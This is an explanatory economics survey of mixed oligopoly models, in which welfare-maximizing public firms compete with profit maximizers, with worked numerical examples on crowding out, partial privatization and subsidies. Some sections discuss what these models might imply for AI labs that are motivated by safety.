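# Mixed oligopoly: welfare-maximizing firms in competition with profit maximizers, and what the models say about safety-motivated AI labs

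## Background: firms with different objectives in one market

A mixed oligopoly is a market with few firms in which at least one tries to maximize social welfare while the others try to maximize profit. With only two firms, it is called a mixed duopoly. Economists call the welfare-maximizing firm the public firm because the state usually owns it, but in the models only its objective matters. They usually compare a mixed oligopoly with a private oligopoly, which is the same market with every firm trying to maximize profit.

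Mixed markets are common. In the United States, De Donder notes in *L'entreprise publique en concurrence* (2005), the Postal Service competes with private carriers for many kinds of mail, and public hospitals, schools and universities operate beside private ones. In Europe, mixed markets also include energy, telecommunications, transport, banking, insurance and broadcasting. Capuano and De Feo report in *Mixed duopoly, privatization and the shadow cost of public funds* (2006) that state-owned enterprises' share of GDP in industrialized countries fell from 8.5% in 1984 to 5% in 2000, after a long series of privatizations. During the same period, however, governments opened many state monopolies to private entrants without selling the incumbent, which created new mixed markets. *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (Poyago-Theotoky, 2024) describes a partial reversal of privatization since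 the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, with governments often setting up new state-owned firms alongside private competitors.

A few profit-seeking firms, each large enough to move the price, will hold back output and charge more than the good costs to make. A government can respond with price controls or antitrust law. The economic case for a public firm is that the government can also run a firm of its own in the market and rely on competition to raise output and lower prices.

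### Surplus, profit and welfare

Suppose a sender would pay up to 10 dollars to have a parcel delivered, the carrier charges 7, and the delivery costs the carrier 4. The sender gains 3 dollars, and consumer surplus is the sum of such gains over all buyers. The carrier's profit is also 3 dollars. Nearly all of this literature defines welfare as consumer surplus plus the profits of all firms, which here is 6 dollars. If the carrier charged 9, the sender would gain 1 dollar and the carrier 5, so welfare would still be 6. A high price lowers welfare only because some people then don't send a parcel.

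In symbols, let p(Q) be the price at which buyers will take a total quantity Q, and let cᵢ(qᵢ) be what it costs firm i to produce qᵢ. A private firm i chooses its output to maximize

πᵢ = p(Q)·qᵢ − cᵢ(qᵢ),

while the public firm, with the label 0, chooses its own output to maximize

W = CS + π₀ + π₁ + … + πₙ = ∫₀^Q p(t) dt − [c₀(q₀) + c₁(q₁) + … + cₙ(qₙ)].

The integral is the total value that buyers place on the Q units, so W is that value minus the cost of making them. A dollar of profit counts the same in W whichever firm earns it, so the public firm gives its own profit no more weight than its rivals' profits.

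Most of the models assume quantity competition, also called Cournot competition. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total produced. De Donder explains why the models use quantities rather than prices. If firms selling identical goods compete on price, the cheapest takes every customer, so even two private firms will undercut each other down to cost, leaving a public firm with nothing to correct.

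A firm's best response is the choice that best serves its objective, given its rivals' choices. Let the price be 100 − Q, where Q is total output, and let each unit cost either firm 10. If a rival makes 30 units, a private firm that makes q units earns (60 − q)q, which is largest at q = 30. If the rival makes 60, the best response drops to 15. Outputs here are strategic substitutes, meaning that a firm produces less when its rival produces more. Prices are often strategic complements, meaning that a firm raises its price when its rival does. For example, if one clinic raises its fee, the clinic across the road gains patients at its old fee and can usually raise its own fee profitably.

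In this example, two private firms each produce 30 units, which is each firm's best response to the other's output. The price is 40, each firm earns 900, consumer surplus is 1,800, and welfare is 3,600. The maximum possible welfare is 4,050, with 90 units sold at a price of 10. Economists call that outcome the first best, the one a planner would choose if it controlled every firm. Private firms stop short of it because a thirty-first unit would sell for about 30 more than it costs but would also lower the price of the firm's other 30 units by about 1 each, which cancels the gain. A public firm ignores that loss because its customers save the same amount. It expands until the price falls to its own marginal cost, the cost of one more unit.

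### When costs are equal

If one of the two firms maximizes welfare instead and nothing else changes, it responds to a private rival producing 30 units by raising its own output to 60, which brings the price down to 10. The private firm's best response to 60 is 15. The public firm then raises its output to 75, the private firm cuts its output to 7.5, and so on until the public firm makes all 90 units. Poyago-Theotoky's general argument is that the public firm always brings the price to cost in equilibrium. A private firm that still produced anything would earn nothing on it, and could earn something by producing a little less and letting the price rise, so its equilibrium output must be zero.

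The result is the first best, but it is nearly useless as economics, because the competition that the model was supposed to describe has vanished and the only policy it supports is letting the state supply the whole market. De Donder reports that one author called this the "Cournot paradox". Private parcel carriers and private hospitals do survive next to public ones, so at least one of the model's assumptions must change.

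Modellers have mostly relaxed their assumptions about cost, in one of two ways. One is to make the public firm less efficient. If its unit cost in the example is 20 and the private firm's stays at 10, the price settles at 20, the public firm makes 70 units and breaks even, and the private firm makes 10 units and earns 100. The private firm's output equals the difference in unit cost, so it produces only because the public firm is less efficient. The public firm still makes seven-eighths of the output, at twice the private firm's unit cost. Capuano and De Feo note that the public firm becomes a monopolist if it has no cost disadvantage, and that the private firm does if the disadvantage is large enough (a public unit cost of 55 or more in this example).

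The other solution is to assume rising marginal cost, where each further unit costs more to make than the one before. Suppose demand is the same, and the tenth unit costs either firm 10, the fortieth 40, and so on. The public firm then stops at 40 units, because the price equals its marginal cost there, and the private firm sells 20. Poyago-Theotoky calls this the canonical model of the field.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. De Donder and Poyago-Theotoky both report that studies comparing state-owned and private firms disagree on which are more efficient, and Capuano and De Feo think constant marginal costs are more realistic for many of the industries in question. *A Mixed Oligopoly Where Private Firms Survive Welfare Maximisation* (2006) argues that conventional models predict only modest gains from a public firm because they assume that it is inefficient or that costs rise. It instead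 keeps private firms in the market by measuring welfare as the product of the parties' payoffs rather than their sum, so that the distribution of payoffs also counts. A finding that public firms do little good may therefore partly reflect the model's cost assumptions.

### From an instrument of regulation to a field of study

Coloma (2006), in *Mergers and Acquisitions in Mixed-Oligopoly Markets*, traces the theory to Merrill and Schneider's 1966 article, *Government Firms in Oligopoly Industries*. The article treated a government firm as a fourth way of controlling an industry, alongside full public ownership, unrestricted private ownership, and private ownership under regulation and antitrust law. In Capuano and De Feo's summary of the model, all firms have the same constant unit cost, each has limited capacity, and the private firms collude. The public firm's presence lowers the price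 and raises total output, and every firm still makes a profit. The capacity limits rule out the trivial outcome in which the public firm serves the whole market. According to Delbono, in *Efficienza in oligopolio*, this was the only early model in which the public firm did not maximize consumer surplus plus profits.

Little work followed for more than a decade. Harris and Wiens (1980), in *Government Enterprise*, could still find virtually no other economic analysis of the problem, and proposed a scheme in which the public firm works out the best total output for the industry and announces that it will produce whatever the private firms don't. A private firm then can't raise the price by holding back output, because the public firm replaces each missing unit. It does best to produce until its marginal cost equals the price, which is also what a planner would want it to do. In the rising-cost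 example above, the public firm would announce a total of about 67 units, and each firm would make half. Without the announcement, the split was 40 and 20.

Harris and Wiens saw that the scheme is weaker when the public firm does not know its rivals' costs and has to find the right total output by trial and error. Private firms that understand the procedure can gain by deliberately producing too little, which raises the public firm's costs and leads it to set a lower target. De Donder adds that rivals must believe the announcement even where carrying it out would mean heavy losses, and that the scheme assumes only the public firm can commit itself in this way. Later work mostly dropped such rules and had all firms simply choose quantities.

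By the end of the 1980s economists were using game theory to build these models. Cremer, Marchand and Thisse (1989), in *The public firm as an instrument for regulating an oligopolistic market*, studied public firms that have fixed costs to cover and may not run a loss, which limits how far they can raise output and lower the price. In the same year De Fraja and Delbono introduced the rising-cost model and found that, with enough private rivals, a public firm can serve welfare better by pursuing profit. Their 1990 survey, *Game Theoretic Models of Mixed Oligopoly*, defined the field as the study of markets where public and private firms compete on equal terms and only with market instruments. Poyago-Theotoky's survey shows that the subject has since spread into trade, research, banking, health care and environmental policy.

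Two assumptions have remained nearly unchanged. The first is that firms are fully rational and can compute the equilibrium, which *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) identifies as still the overwhelming practice. The second, in the standard models, is that the public firm actually pursues its official objective. Coloma dates doubts about this to 1984, when economists began to suggest that state-owned firms might serve their managers or politicians, or pursue sales. In Coloma's own model, the public firm spends as much as its revenue allows, and the results are quite different. When unit costs are low, two private firms yield more welfare than one public and one private firm.

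### Why the question now comes up for AI

Some AI developers say that reducing the risk of catastrophe is a goal beside or above profit. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power with developers that state no such goal. The safety-motivated labs are mostly private companies, but a theory can still treat them as public firms if it defines a public firm by its objective rather than its owner. For research, Poyago-Theotoky already extends the term "public firm" to nonprofit scientific institutions and university laboratories.

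The model has an important gap when applied to safety-motivated labs, because W counts only buyers and firms. A catastrophe would fall largely on people who are neither, so a lab that cares about it is maximizing something like W minus the expected harm, and that harm may grow with every firm's output. The standard public firm wants the industry to produce more until price equals marginal cost, whereas a safety-motivated lab may want it to produce less, or more slowly. The canonical model's rising marginal costs may also describe AI badly, since much of the expense of an AI model comes before the first sale.

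What we can learn about AI from the theory of mixed oligopoly is still an open question, and the answer depends on three others. The first is whether a firm with a wider objective disciplines its rivals, so that they lower prices, raise quality or take more care, or crowds them out, so that they produce less, invest less or leave the market. In the example with unequal costs it does both, since the price falls and the private firm shrinks. For a postal service, shrinking its rivals is a side effect, but for a lab that thinks its rivals are reckless, it might be the goal.

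The presence of a welfare-maximizing firm may raise or lower the total effort that goes into research. More effort is beneficial when firms are competing to develop a cheaper drug and the market supplies too little research, but less clearly so when they are competing to develop a more capable AI system and haste makes an accident more likely.

Some mixed oligopoly results depend on how surplus is calculated, such as the public firm's tendency to price at marginal cost. There is no reason to expect these results to carry over when the firm's objective includes the risk of catastrophe instead of consumer prices. Results that depend only on how one firm's best response changes with another's choice are more likely to carry over.

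## Output competition: how a public firm disciplines or displaces private rivals

De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, used their rising-cost model to compare four arrangements for a market where one public firm faces n private firms with the same costs. In the first, the public firm maximizes welfare and chooses its output before the others. In the second, it maximizes welfare but all firms choose at once. In the third, it maximizes its own profit, making the market a private oligopoly. In the fourth, the government owns the whole industry. A small example shows why a public firm with enough private rivals can produce higher welfare by maximizing profit than by trying to maximize welfare directly.

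### One private rival

Suppose the price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and a firm that makes q units has a total cost of q²/2, so its marginal cost is q. A private firm whose rival makes r units earns (1 − r − q)q − q²/2, and it maximizes this profit by making q = (1 − r)/3 units. Two such firms make 0.25 units each. The price is 0.50, twice the marginal cost, and welfare is 0.3125.

If one of the firms maximizes welfare instead, it expands output until its marginal cost equals the price, so its best response to the private firm's output r is (1 − r)/2. In equilibrium, the public firm makes 0.40 units and the private firm makes 0.20. Total output rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the price falls to 0.40, and welfare rises to 0.3200.

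The public firm therefore lowers the price and displaces some of the private firm's output at the same time. The private firm produces a fifth less than before, and its profit falls from 0.094 to 0.060. It isn't competing any harder, and its cutback by itself would raise the price. The price falls only because the public firm adds 0.15 units while the private firm withdraws 0.05.

The welfare gain is small because the extra output is expensive to produce. A public firm improves allocative efficiency, bringing the industry's total output closer to the right amount, but it reduces productive efficiency, so the industry no longer produces that output as cheaply as it could. De Donder treats this trade-off as central to the literature. With rising marginal costs, any total is cheapest to produce when the firms share it equally. If each firm made 0.30 units, welfare would be 0.3300, which is 0.0175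 more than in the private duopoly. But the public firm makes 0.40 and the private firm 0.20, so the last unit costs 0.40 at the public firm and 0.20 at the private one. This uneven split raises total cost by 0.0100, which reduces the gain to 0.0075.

### More private rivals

Against n private rivals, each private firm makes 1/(n + 4) units and the public firm makes twice that. Welfare is

W(mixed) = (n² + 7n + 8) / (2(n + 4)²).

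If all n + 1 firms maximize profit, each makes 1/(n + 3) units and welfare is

W(private) = (n + 1)(n + 4) / (2(n + 3)²).

| Private rivals | Total output, one firm public | Total output, all private | Welfare, one firm public | Welfare, all private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.3200 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.3611 | 0.3600 |
| 3 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.3878 | 0.3889 |
| 5 | 0.778 | 0.750 | 0.4198 | 0.4219 |
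| 10 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.4541 | 0.4556 |

The difference between the two formulas has the same sign as 8 − n − n², where n is the number of rivals. The public firm therefore helps when it has one or two rivals and does harm when it has three or more, even though it always raises total output.

This is partly because a private market with many firms is already fairly competitive, which leaves less for a public firm to correct, and partly because crowding out gets worse as the number of rivals grows. When the public firm makes one more unit, the n private firms together cut back by n/(n + 2) units, which is a third of a unit with one rival, three-fifths with three and five-sixths with ten. The public firm's last unit also costs twice as much as a private firm's. With ten rivals, most of the output the public firm adds therefore replaces output that private firms would have made more cheaply.

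Given what its rivals produce, the public firm is right to expand until price equals marginal cost. But it overlooks that the rivals would have produced more if they had expected it to produce less. If it switches to maximizing profit against three rivals, its output drops from 0.286 to 0.167, and each rival's rises from 0.143 to 0.167. Total output falls, but dividing production equally saves more in costs than the lost output was worth. Instructing the public firm to pursue profit commits it to producing less. This is a crude method, and a mixed objective or moving first usually does better (moving first gives welfare of 0.3214 against one rival).

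The harm in the example never exceeds about half a percent of welfare. As De Donder points out, a public firm always raises consumer surplus here, and total welfare falls because the private firms lose profit. With three rivals, buyers gain 0.0329, the private firms lose 0.0332 and the public firm loses 0.0009. A government that valued a dollar of profit at 96 cents would already prefer to keep the firm public. The advice to imitate a profit maximizer therefore depends on counting rivals' profits in full, which a safety-motivated lab has no obvious reason to do, although the crowding out occurs however surplus is counted.

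The comparison also holds the number of firms fixed, whereas safety-motivated labs have often been new firms. Suppose a third firm joins two private ones. Before subtracting its setup cost, welfare rises from 0.3125 to 0.3611 if the newcomer is public and to 0.3600 if it is private, so almost all of the gain comes from having another firm.

The turning point at three rivals is specific to this example. If marginal cost rises only a tenth as steeply, an uneven split of output wastes less, and the public firm still helps against three rivals. If it rises five times as steeply, the public firm produces only a fifth more than each rival and helps against as many as six. The general pattern holds more widely. *Market Concentration, Privatization Policies, and Heterogeneity among Private Firms in Mixed Oligopolies* (Haraguchi and Matsumura, 2021) reports that Matsumura and Shimizu found it in 2010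 with several public firms, with unequal costs and with differentiated products. The 2021 paper adds that simply counting rivals can mislead. In the running example, a second private rival whose marginal cost rises more than five times as steeply as the first's weakens the case for having the public firm pursue profit.

De Donder describes a 2004 model by Bárcena-Ruiz and Garzón in which output causes pollution. Privatizing the public firm lowers total output and therefore pollution, which can make privatization worthwhile where it otherwise wouldn't be. In the running example with one rival, harm of more than 0.075 per unit would be enough if neither firm took it into account. A firm that does take the harm into account produces less, but one rival offsets a third of the reduction by producing more, and three rivals together offset three-fifths. Rivals would offset part of a lab's safety-motivated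 slowdown in the same way wherever their choices are strategic substitutes for its own.

### When firms set prices

In the models above, firms choose quantities. If products differ, price competition is also workable, because a private firm keeps some customers even when the public firm charges less. *Cournot-Bertrand Comparison in a Mixed Oligopoly* (Haraguchi and Matsumura, 2015) compares price and quantity competition in such a market, with one public firm, n private firms, linear demand and constant marginal cost. The same model can also show what a public firm adds under each kind of competition. The figures below assume equal costs and a degree of substitution of one half, on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. They also assume that the most anyone would pay for a product is its unit cost plus 1.

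| Firms choose | Private rivals | Welfare, all private | Welfare, one firm public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 1 | 0.560 | 0.612 |
| Quantities | 5 | 0.815 | 0.810 |
| Prices | 1 | 0.593 | 0.626 |
| Prices | 5 | 0.840 | 0.841 |

In the running example, where firms compete on quantity, the public firm already does harm when it faces five rivals. When firms compete on price in this model, the public firm helps against any number of rivals. Prices here are strategic complements, so when the public firm charges less, the private firms do too, and every price moves towards cost. The public firm disciplines its rivals more fully than in the running example because their reactions add to its effect.

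Claude and Hindriks (2004), in *Strategic Privatization and Regulation Policy in Mixed Markets*, explain the same mechanism through privatization. If a government privatizes the public firm, that firm raises its price, the private firm follows, and buyers pay more for both products. With complementary products, such as printers and ink, they find the reverse. Ghosh and Mitra (2008), in *Comparing Bertrand and Cournot Outcomes in the Presence of Public Firms*, proved for a linear duopoly with substitutes that some degree of privatization always raises welfare under quantity competition, but no degree does under price competition.

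A public firm crowds out less private output when firms set prices than when they set quantities. Ghosh and Mitra show that a public firm ends up selling at cost if it chooses its quantity, but slightly above cost if it chooses its price. Raising its price slightly above cost loses almost no welfare on its own sales and sends some customers to the private firm, which is selling too little. In the example with one rival, the public firm's presence reduces the private firm's output by 29% under quantity competition and by 14% under price competition.

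Haraguchi and Matsumura found that in a market with one public firm, price competition gives higher welfare than quantity competition, however many private firms there are. With up to four private firms, each also earns more under price competition, because the public firm competes less aggressively on price than on quantity. With five or more, each may earn less, because its rivals are mostly other private firms, which compete more aggressively on price.

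It is less clear whether firms in a real market compete on price or quantity. In Haraguchi and Matsumura's model, each firm chooses whether to commit to a price or a quantity, and the public firm always chooses a price. A single private rival does the same, a result that *Equilibrium Coexistence of Public and Private Firms* (Mitra, Pal and colleagues, 2019) reaches for duopolies under very general demand. But with two or more private firms, one of them may prefer to commit to a quantity, because setting a price makes the other private firms more aggressive. Suppliers can also affect which kind of competition calls for more privatization. *Reversal of Bertrand-Cournot Ranking for Optimal Privatization Level* (Paul and De, 2023) studies a duopoly that buys a key input from a foreign monopolist, and finds that price competition calls for more privatization if the monopolist charges the two firms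 different prices.

*The Kreps-Scheinkman game in mixed duopolies* (Bakó and Tasnádi, 2014) showed that if firms first commit to quantities and then compete on price, the outcome is the same as under quantity competition, with or without a public firm. AI developers secure computing capacity well before they sell its use. Where that capacity limits sales, the quantity model may describe AI better, and its less favorable results for the public firm would apply.

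### Capacity limits

A public firm may also be too small to serve the whole market. Take the earlier example, with a price of 100 − Q and a unit cost of 10 for both firms, and suppose the public firm can make at most f units. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* shows that the public firm fills its capacity. The private firm then makes 45 − f/2 units, so each unit of public capacity displaces half a unit of private output. If f is 30, both firms make 30 units, as two profit maximizers would. The public firm's objective affects the market only when its capacity exceeds what a profit maximizer would use. If f is 50, the private firm makes 20 units and the price is 30, compared with 40 in the private duopoly.

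Under price competition, a capacity-limited public firm can discipline its rivals without displacing them. Rácz and Tasnádi (2015), in *A Bertrand-Edgeworth oligopoly with a public firm*, study firms that sell identical goods at the same unit cost, each up to a fixed capacity. Suppose buyers take 100 − p units at price p, production costs nothing, and three firms can make 40, 30 and 30 units. If all three maximize profit, no fixed set of prices is stable, so they vary their prices at random and never charge less than 10.

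If the largest firm is public, all three firms can settle at a price of 7.50. The public firm lets each private firm sell all 30 of its units and serves the remaining 32.5 units of demand. It also lets them know that if either one charges more, it will sell up to its full capacity of 40 units. A private firm that raised its price to p would then have only 30 − p units of demand left, from which it could earn at most 225. It already earns that much by selling 30 units at 7.50, so it has no reason to raise its price.

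The arrangement works if the public firm is at least as large as its largest private rival, and if the rivals believe its rule for sharing customers. The second condition is demanding, and economists found the same weakness in Harris and Wiens's announcement scheme. *Does Timing of Decisions in a Mixed Duopoly Matter?* (Balogh and Tasnádi, 2012) likewise finds that replacing a private firm with a public one in a duopoly raises welfare. But *Bertrand-Edgeworth duopoly with a socially concerned firm* (Nagy and Tasnádi) finds full privatization best in a similar duopoly where one firm pursues a mixture of profit and surplus. The case for public firms in capacity-limited markets seems to depend heavily on what the firm maximizes.

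### When the public firm has higher costs

In the running example the two firms are equally efficient. If the public firm's marginal cost instead rises more steeply than its private rival's, whether it should stay public depends on whether privatization would cure the inefficiency. If it would not, the firm is better public as long as its marginal cost rises less than 2.12 times as steeply as the rival's. If it would, the limit is only 1.13 times. Claude and Hindriks describe the same trade-off for constant unit costs: when a public firm turns towards profit, the industry produces less, but production shifts to the lower-cost firm. With a price of 100 − Q and a private unit cost of 10, the firm is better public up to a unit cost of 21.25 if privatization would not cure the inefficiency, and up to about 15.50 if it would.

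Public ownership might lower costs, according to a 1993 argument by De Fraja that Poyago-Theotoky reports. A government that cares about buyers as well as profit gains more from an efficiency improvement than a private owner does, so it may push its managers harder. Some apparent inefficiency is also not a social cost. In the model by Cremer and colleagues, as De Donder describes it, public firms pay higher wages, which transfer money from the firm to its workers. These wages reduce welfare only because a public firm that may not run a loss must restrict output to cover its wage bill.

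The tighter limit applies to a safety-motivated lab's spending on testing and safeguards, because that cost would disappear if the lab dropped its goal. Even a modest safety budget could make such a lab look worse than another profit maximizer if surplus is the only measure. But surplus leaves out whatever harm the testing prevents, and preventing that harm is the reason for the spending.

### Why not own every firm?

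If public and private firms are equally efficient, these models imply that the government should own the entire industry so that it can set each firm's output, which is a problem for a theory of mixed markets. In the running example with two firms, each would make a third of a unit and welfare would be 0.3333, compared with 0.3200 in the mixed duopoly. With four firms, the figures are 0.4000 and 0.3878.

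Even if public ownership makes a firm's marginal cost rise more steeply, a mixed duopoly is never the best arrangement in the two-firm example. Public ownership of both firms is still best if the increase in steepness is below 20%, and public ownership of neither is best above that.

De Donder's reply uses the economist Joseph Stiglitz's list of government failures: governments lack information, can't fully control how private firms react, can't fully control their own bureaucracies, and work within political limits. Models of mixed oligopoly nearly always leave out all of these except the reactions of private firms, which stop being a problem when there are no private firms. Full public ownership comes out best in these models because the modellers have assumed away most of its disadvantages.

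That seems right, but it also weakens the case for a single public firm, which has a bureaucracy and answers to politicians too. Cremer and colleagues' model gives a more specific answer, based on fixed costs. When fixed costs and the public wage premium are both low, one public firm is better than several, because each must break even and two would each sell too little to expand as far as one could alone. The objection hardly matters for a private lab with a safety mission, because such a lab can't take over its competitors. The useful comparison is between a market that includes the lab and the same market with a profit maximizer in its place.

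## How much weight a part-public firm should give to profit

Governments often sell only part of a state-owned firm, which leaves its managers answering to the treasury and to private shareholders at once. Matsumura (1998), in *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly*, modelled such a firm as maximizing

θ × (its own profit) + (1 − θ) × (welfare).

The profit weight θ runs from 0, for a pure welfare maximizer, to 1, for an ordinary private firm. The government first sets θ by deciding how many shares to sell, and the firms then choose their outputs knowing θ. De Fraja and Delbono had compared only the two extremes. Matsumura found that in a duopoly, under moderate conditions, neither extreme is best.

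### Why some weight on profit helps

In the running example with one private rival, a public firm with θ = 0 makes 0.40 units, the rival makes 0.20, and the price is 0.40. Suppose the public firm cuts its output by 0.01. Buyers valued those goods at about 0.40 per unit, which is also about what they cost to make, so the cut itself lowers welfare by less than 0.0001. The rival responds by making 0.0033 units more. Buyers value that output at 0.40 per unit too, but it costs the rival only 0.20 per unit to make, so welfare rises by nearly 0.0007.

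Larger cuts do more harm, because the price rises above the public firm's marginal cost. The public firm should stop cutting when its output reaches 0.357 units. At that point, one more unit would be worth 0.071 more than it cost, but it would also displace a third of a unit at the rival, where output is worth 0.214 more per unit than it costs. That loss is a third of 0.214, or 0.071, which cancels the gain. A firm with θ = 0.2 chooses exactly this output.

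Full privatization gives profit too much weight. At θ = 1, each firm's last unit is worth 0.25 more than it costs. Another unit from the privatized firm would gain 0.25 and reduce the rival's output by only a third of a unit, so the privatized firm is producing too little.

In *Competition and Privatization Policy*, Matsumura and Okamura (2009) derive a formula for the best weight on profit. With the running example's costs and n private rivals, this weight is n/(n + 4).

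| Private rivals | Best θ | Welfare at θ = 0 | Welfare at best θ | Welfare at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.3200 | 0.3214 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.3611 | 0.3636 | 0.3600 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.3878 | 0.3906 | 0.3889 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.4198 | 0.4224 | 0.4219 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.4541 | 0.4557 | 0.4556 |

With three rivals, the best weight on profit, θ, is 3/7, which gives higher welfare than either a fully public or a fully private firm. So the finding that a public firm does harm against three or more rivals is about public firms that give profit no weight. The best θ rises with the number of rivals because each rival then produces less, at a lower marginal cost, so shifting production to them saves more.

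In every row, though, the best θ adds less than 1% to the welfare of the better extreme. Buyers are also worse off. With one rival, they lose 0.0167 when θ rises from 0 to 0.2, while the public firm gains 0.0093 and its rival 0.0089. A government that cared somewhat more about buyers than about profits would keep θ at zero.

Against one rival, the best θ does as well as moving first, because the public firm then produces what it would choose if it moved first and anticipated its rival's reaction. Consistent with this, a later paper with nearly the same title as Matsumura's, *Partial Privatization in Mixed Duopoly: Comparing Cournot and Stackelberg Models*, finds that a public leader should be partly privatized only if the government values consumer surplus above profit.

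### How the best weight depends on costs and rivalry

The slope of marginal cost in the running example happens to be the one at which the best θ is highest. Against one rival, the best θ falls to 0.08 if marginal cost rises a tenth as steeply, and to 0.12 if it rises five times as steeply.

With constant unit costs, the best weight on profit, θ, can be as low as zero or as high as 1. In the earlier example, the price is 100 − Q and the private firm's unit cost is 10. Assume that selling shares does not change the public firm's efficiency. If the public firm's unit cost is also 10, the best θ is zero, because the public firm then supplies the whole market and has no rival to shift production to. If its unit cost is 20, the best θ is 0.2. Compared with θ = 0, the price rises from 20 to 30, the public firm's output falls from 70 to 50, the private firm's rises from 10 to 20, and welfare rises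 from 3,300 to 3,350. If the public firm's unit cost is 28 or more, the best θ is 1. Matsumura's "moderate conditions" therefore exclude a public firm that drives its rival out, and they also have to exclude one that is much less efficient than its rival.

Matsumura and Okamura mainly studied what happens when firms care about beating each other. In their model, each private firm maximizes its own profit minus a fraction α of its rivals' profits, and the part-public firm's profit term has the same form. The best θ falls as α rises. In the running example with one rival, it drops from 0.20 to 0.07 as α goes from 0 to 0.5. A firm that wants to outdo its rival produces more, so its marginal cost is closer to the price and there is less to gain by shifting more production to it. More competition can therefore raise or lower the best profit weight, depending on whether it means more rivals or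 fiercer ones.

### When a subsidy makes ownership irrelevant

A government can also pay firms to produce more. White proved in 1996, for linear demand and rising marginal cost, that if the government pays every firm the right per-unit subsidy, welfare is the same whether or not it privatizes the public firm. Economists call this the privatization neutrality theorem. Lin and Matsumura (2017), in *Optimal Privatization and Uniform Subsidy Policies*, extended it to general demand and cost functions in a duopoly, and to every value of θ.

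In the running example with one rival, the first best has each firm making a third of a unit at a price of a third. A private firm would normally stop short of that to keep the price up. A subsidy of s per unit offsets this motive exactly when s equals the firm's first-best output, which here is also a third. If q₀ is the part-public firm's output, the firm expands until

(price − marginal cost) + θ(s − q₀) = 0.

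At the first best, both brackets are zero, so θ multiplies zero and its value doesn't matter. Welfare is 0.3333, higher than at any profit weight without a subsidy.

Lin and Matsumura recount that later authors found the theorem still holds if the public firm moves first or last, if products differ, and if the private firms pursue something other than profit. But it fails if the two firms' costs differ, because their first-best outputs then differ too, and the right subsidy for the private firm is wrong for the public one. Suppose the public firm's marginal cost rises twice as steeply as its rival's. It should make 0.2 units and the rival 0.4, which requires a subsidy of 0.4. A public firm with θ = 0 still makes 0.2, because a subsidy is a transfer and does not affect welfare. With any higher θ, the subsidy leads it to make too much. Lin and Matsumura show that θ = 0 is best here whichever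 firm has the lower costs, the reverse of Matsumura's result without subsidies.

Tomaru and Wang (2018), in *Optimal Privatization and Subsidization Policies in a Mixed Duopoly*, also find that a privatized firm overproduces under the best subsidy. In their model, privatization can narrow the cost gap, and partial privatization is best unless the gap narrows a great deal.

*Privatization neutrality theorem in a mixed oligopoly with firm asymmetry* (Hamada, 2016) shows that a separate subsidy rate for each firm restores neutrality. Lin and Matsumura consider this unrealistic, since a market with many firms would need many rates and treating firms unequally would be politically difficult. The government would also have to know every firm's costs, and a government that knew that much would have little need for a public firm. Neutrality also fails if foreigners own part of the private firm, because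 some of the subsidy then leaves the country. Poyago-Theotoky notes that the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization have tended to disapprove of output subsidies, while the theorem generally doesn't hold for research subsidies, which are less controversial.

### The cost of public money

The neutrality theorem treats subsidies as free, but governments have to raise the money. Taxes discourage some work and trade, so raising a dollar costs society more than a dollar. Economists call the extra cost the shadow cost of public funds, or λ. Sato and Matsumura (2017), in *Shadow Cost of Public Funds and Privatization Policies*, cite estimates of about 0.3 for developed countries and more than 1 for developing ones, as well as recent estimates above 1 even in some developed countries.

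The two firms in the example together receive a subsidy of 0.222, two-thirds of all the welfare the market creates. If both are private and λ is 0.3, raising that sum costs an extra 0.067, which cuts welfare from 0.333 to 0.267. Without any subsidy, welfare would be 0.3125. Once λ exceeds 0.25, even a tiny subsidy to these two firms lowers welfare. The government then no longer wants the subsidy that makes θ irrelevant, and *Mixed duopoly, privatization, and subsidization with excess burden of taxation* (Matsumura and Tomaru, 2013) confirms that privatization affects welfare in this case.

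Costly public money also changes how a public firm behaves when there is no subsidy. The firm's profits reduce the taxes the government has to raise, so a fully public firm holds back output as if it had a profit weight of λ/(1 + λ), or 0.23 when λ is 0.3. The government therefore has less reason to increase the firm's profit weight by selling shares. Sato and Matsumura show that, in a duopoly with λ no greater than 1, θ = 0 is best whenever the private firm's output at θ = 0 is at most λ times the public firm's. More private output is beneficial, but it lowers the price the public firm receives, which costs the treasury money. In the running example, the best θ is 0.20 when λ is zero, 0.19 when λ is 0.3, and 0.15 when λ is 0.5. It reaches zero when λ is about 0.71.

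The pattern does not hold above λ = 1, where selling the first few shares makes the public firm produce more, because the state receives less of the profit and so has less reason to hold back output. Full public ownership is almost never best in that range, and where it is, some degree of partial privatization does equally well.

These results depend on what else the model includes. Chen, Lee and Wang (2018) add subsidies and foreign owners, and find that the optimal degree of privatization rises with λ. *Privatization in oligopoly* (Capuano and De Feo, 2010) compares only full public and full private ownership, but lets the order of moves depend on ownership. It finds that privatization raises welfare only if it makes the firm more efficient, and that even an inefficient public firm may be worth keeping.

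### Where an extreme is best again

Matsumura's argument depends on the private rival producing more when the public firm produces less. Under price competition, the rival raises its price when the public firm does, which is why Ghosh and Mitra found no gain from any degree of privatization in their linear duopoly. Masuda and Sato (2017), in *Partial Privatization under Multimarket Price Competition*, prove that θ = 0 is also best in a duopoly with fairly general demand. As before, a small rise in the public firm's own price has no first-order effect on welfare, but the rival's price is already too high, so raising it further reduces welfare.

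They also show how the best θ can become positive again. Suppose a public bus company is the only one serving the countryside but competes with a private company in the city, and each extra passenger costs more as its total number of passengers grows. With a higher θ, it raises rural fares and carries fewer rural passengers. This lowers its marginal cost in the city, where it may then charge less. If the two city services are similar enough, the private company also cuts its fares, and welfare rises. Kawasaki and Naito (2019), in *Partial Privatization under Asymmetric Multi-Market Competition*, study a public firm in a similar position and find that partial privatization is better when the contested market is large and full public ownership is better when it is small.

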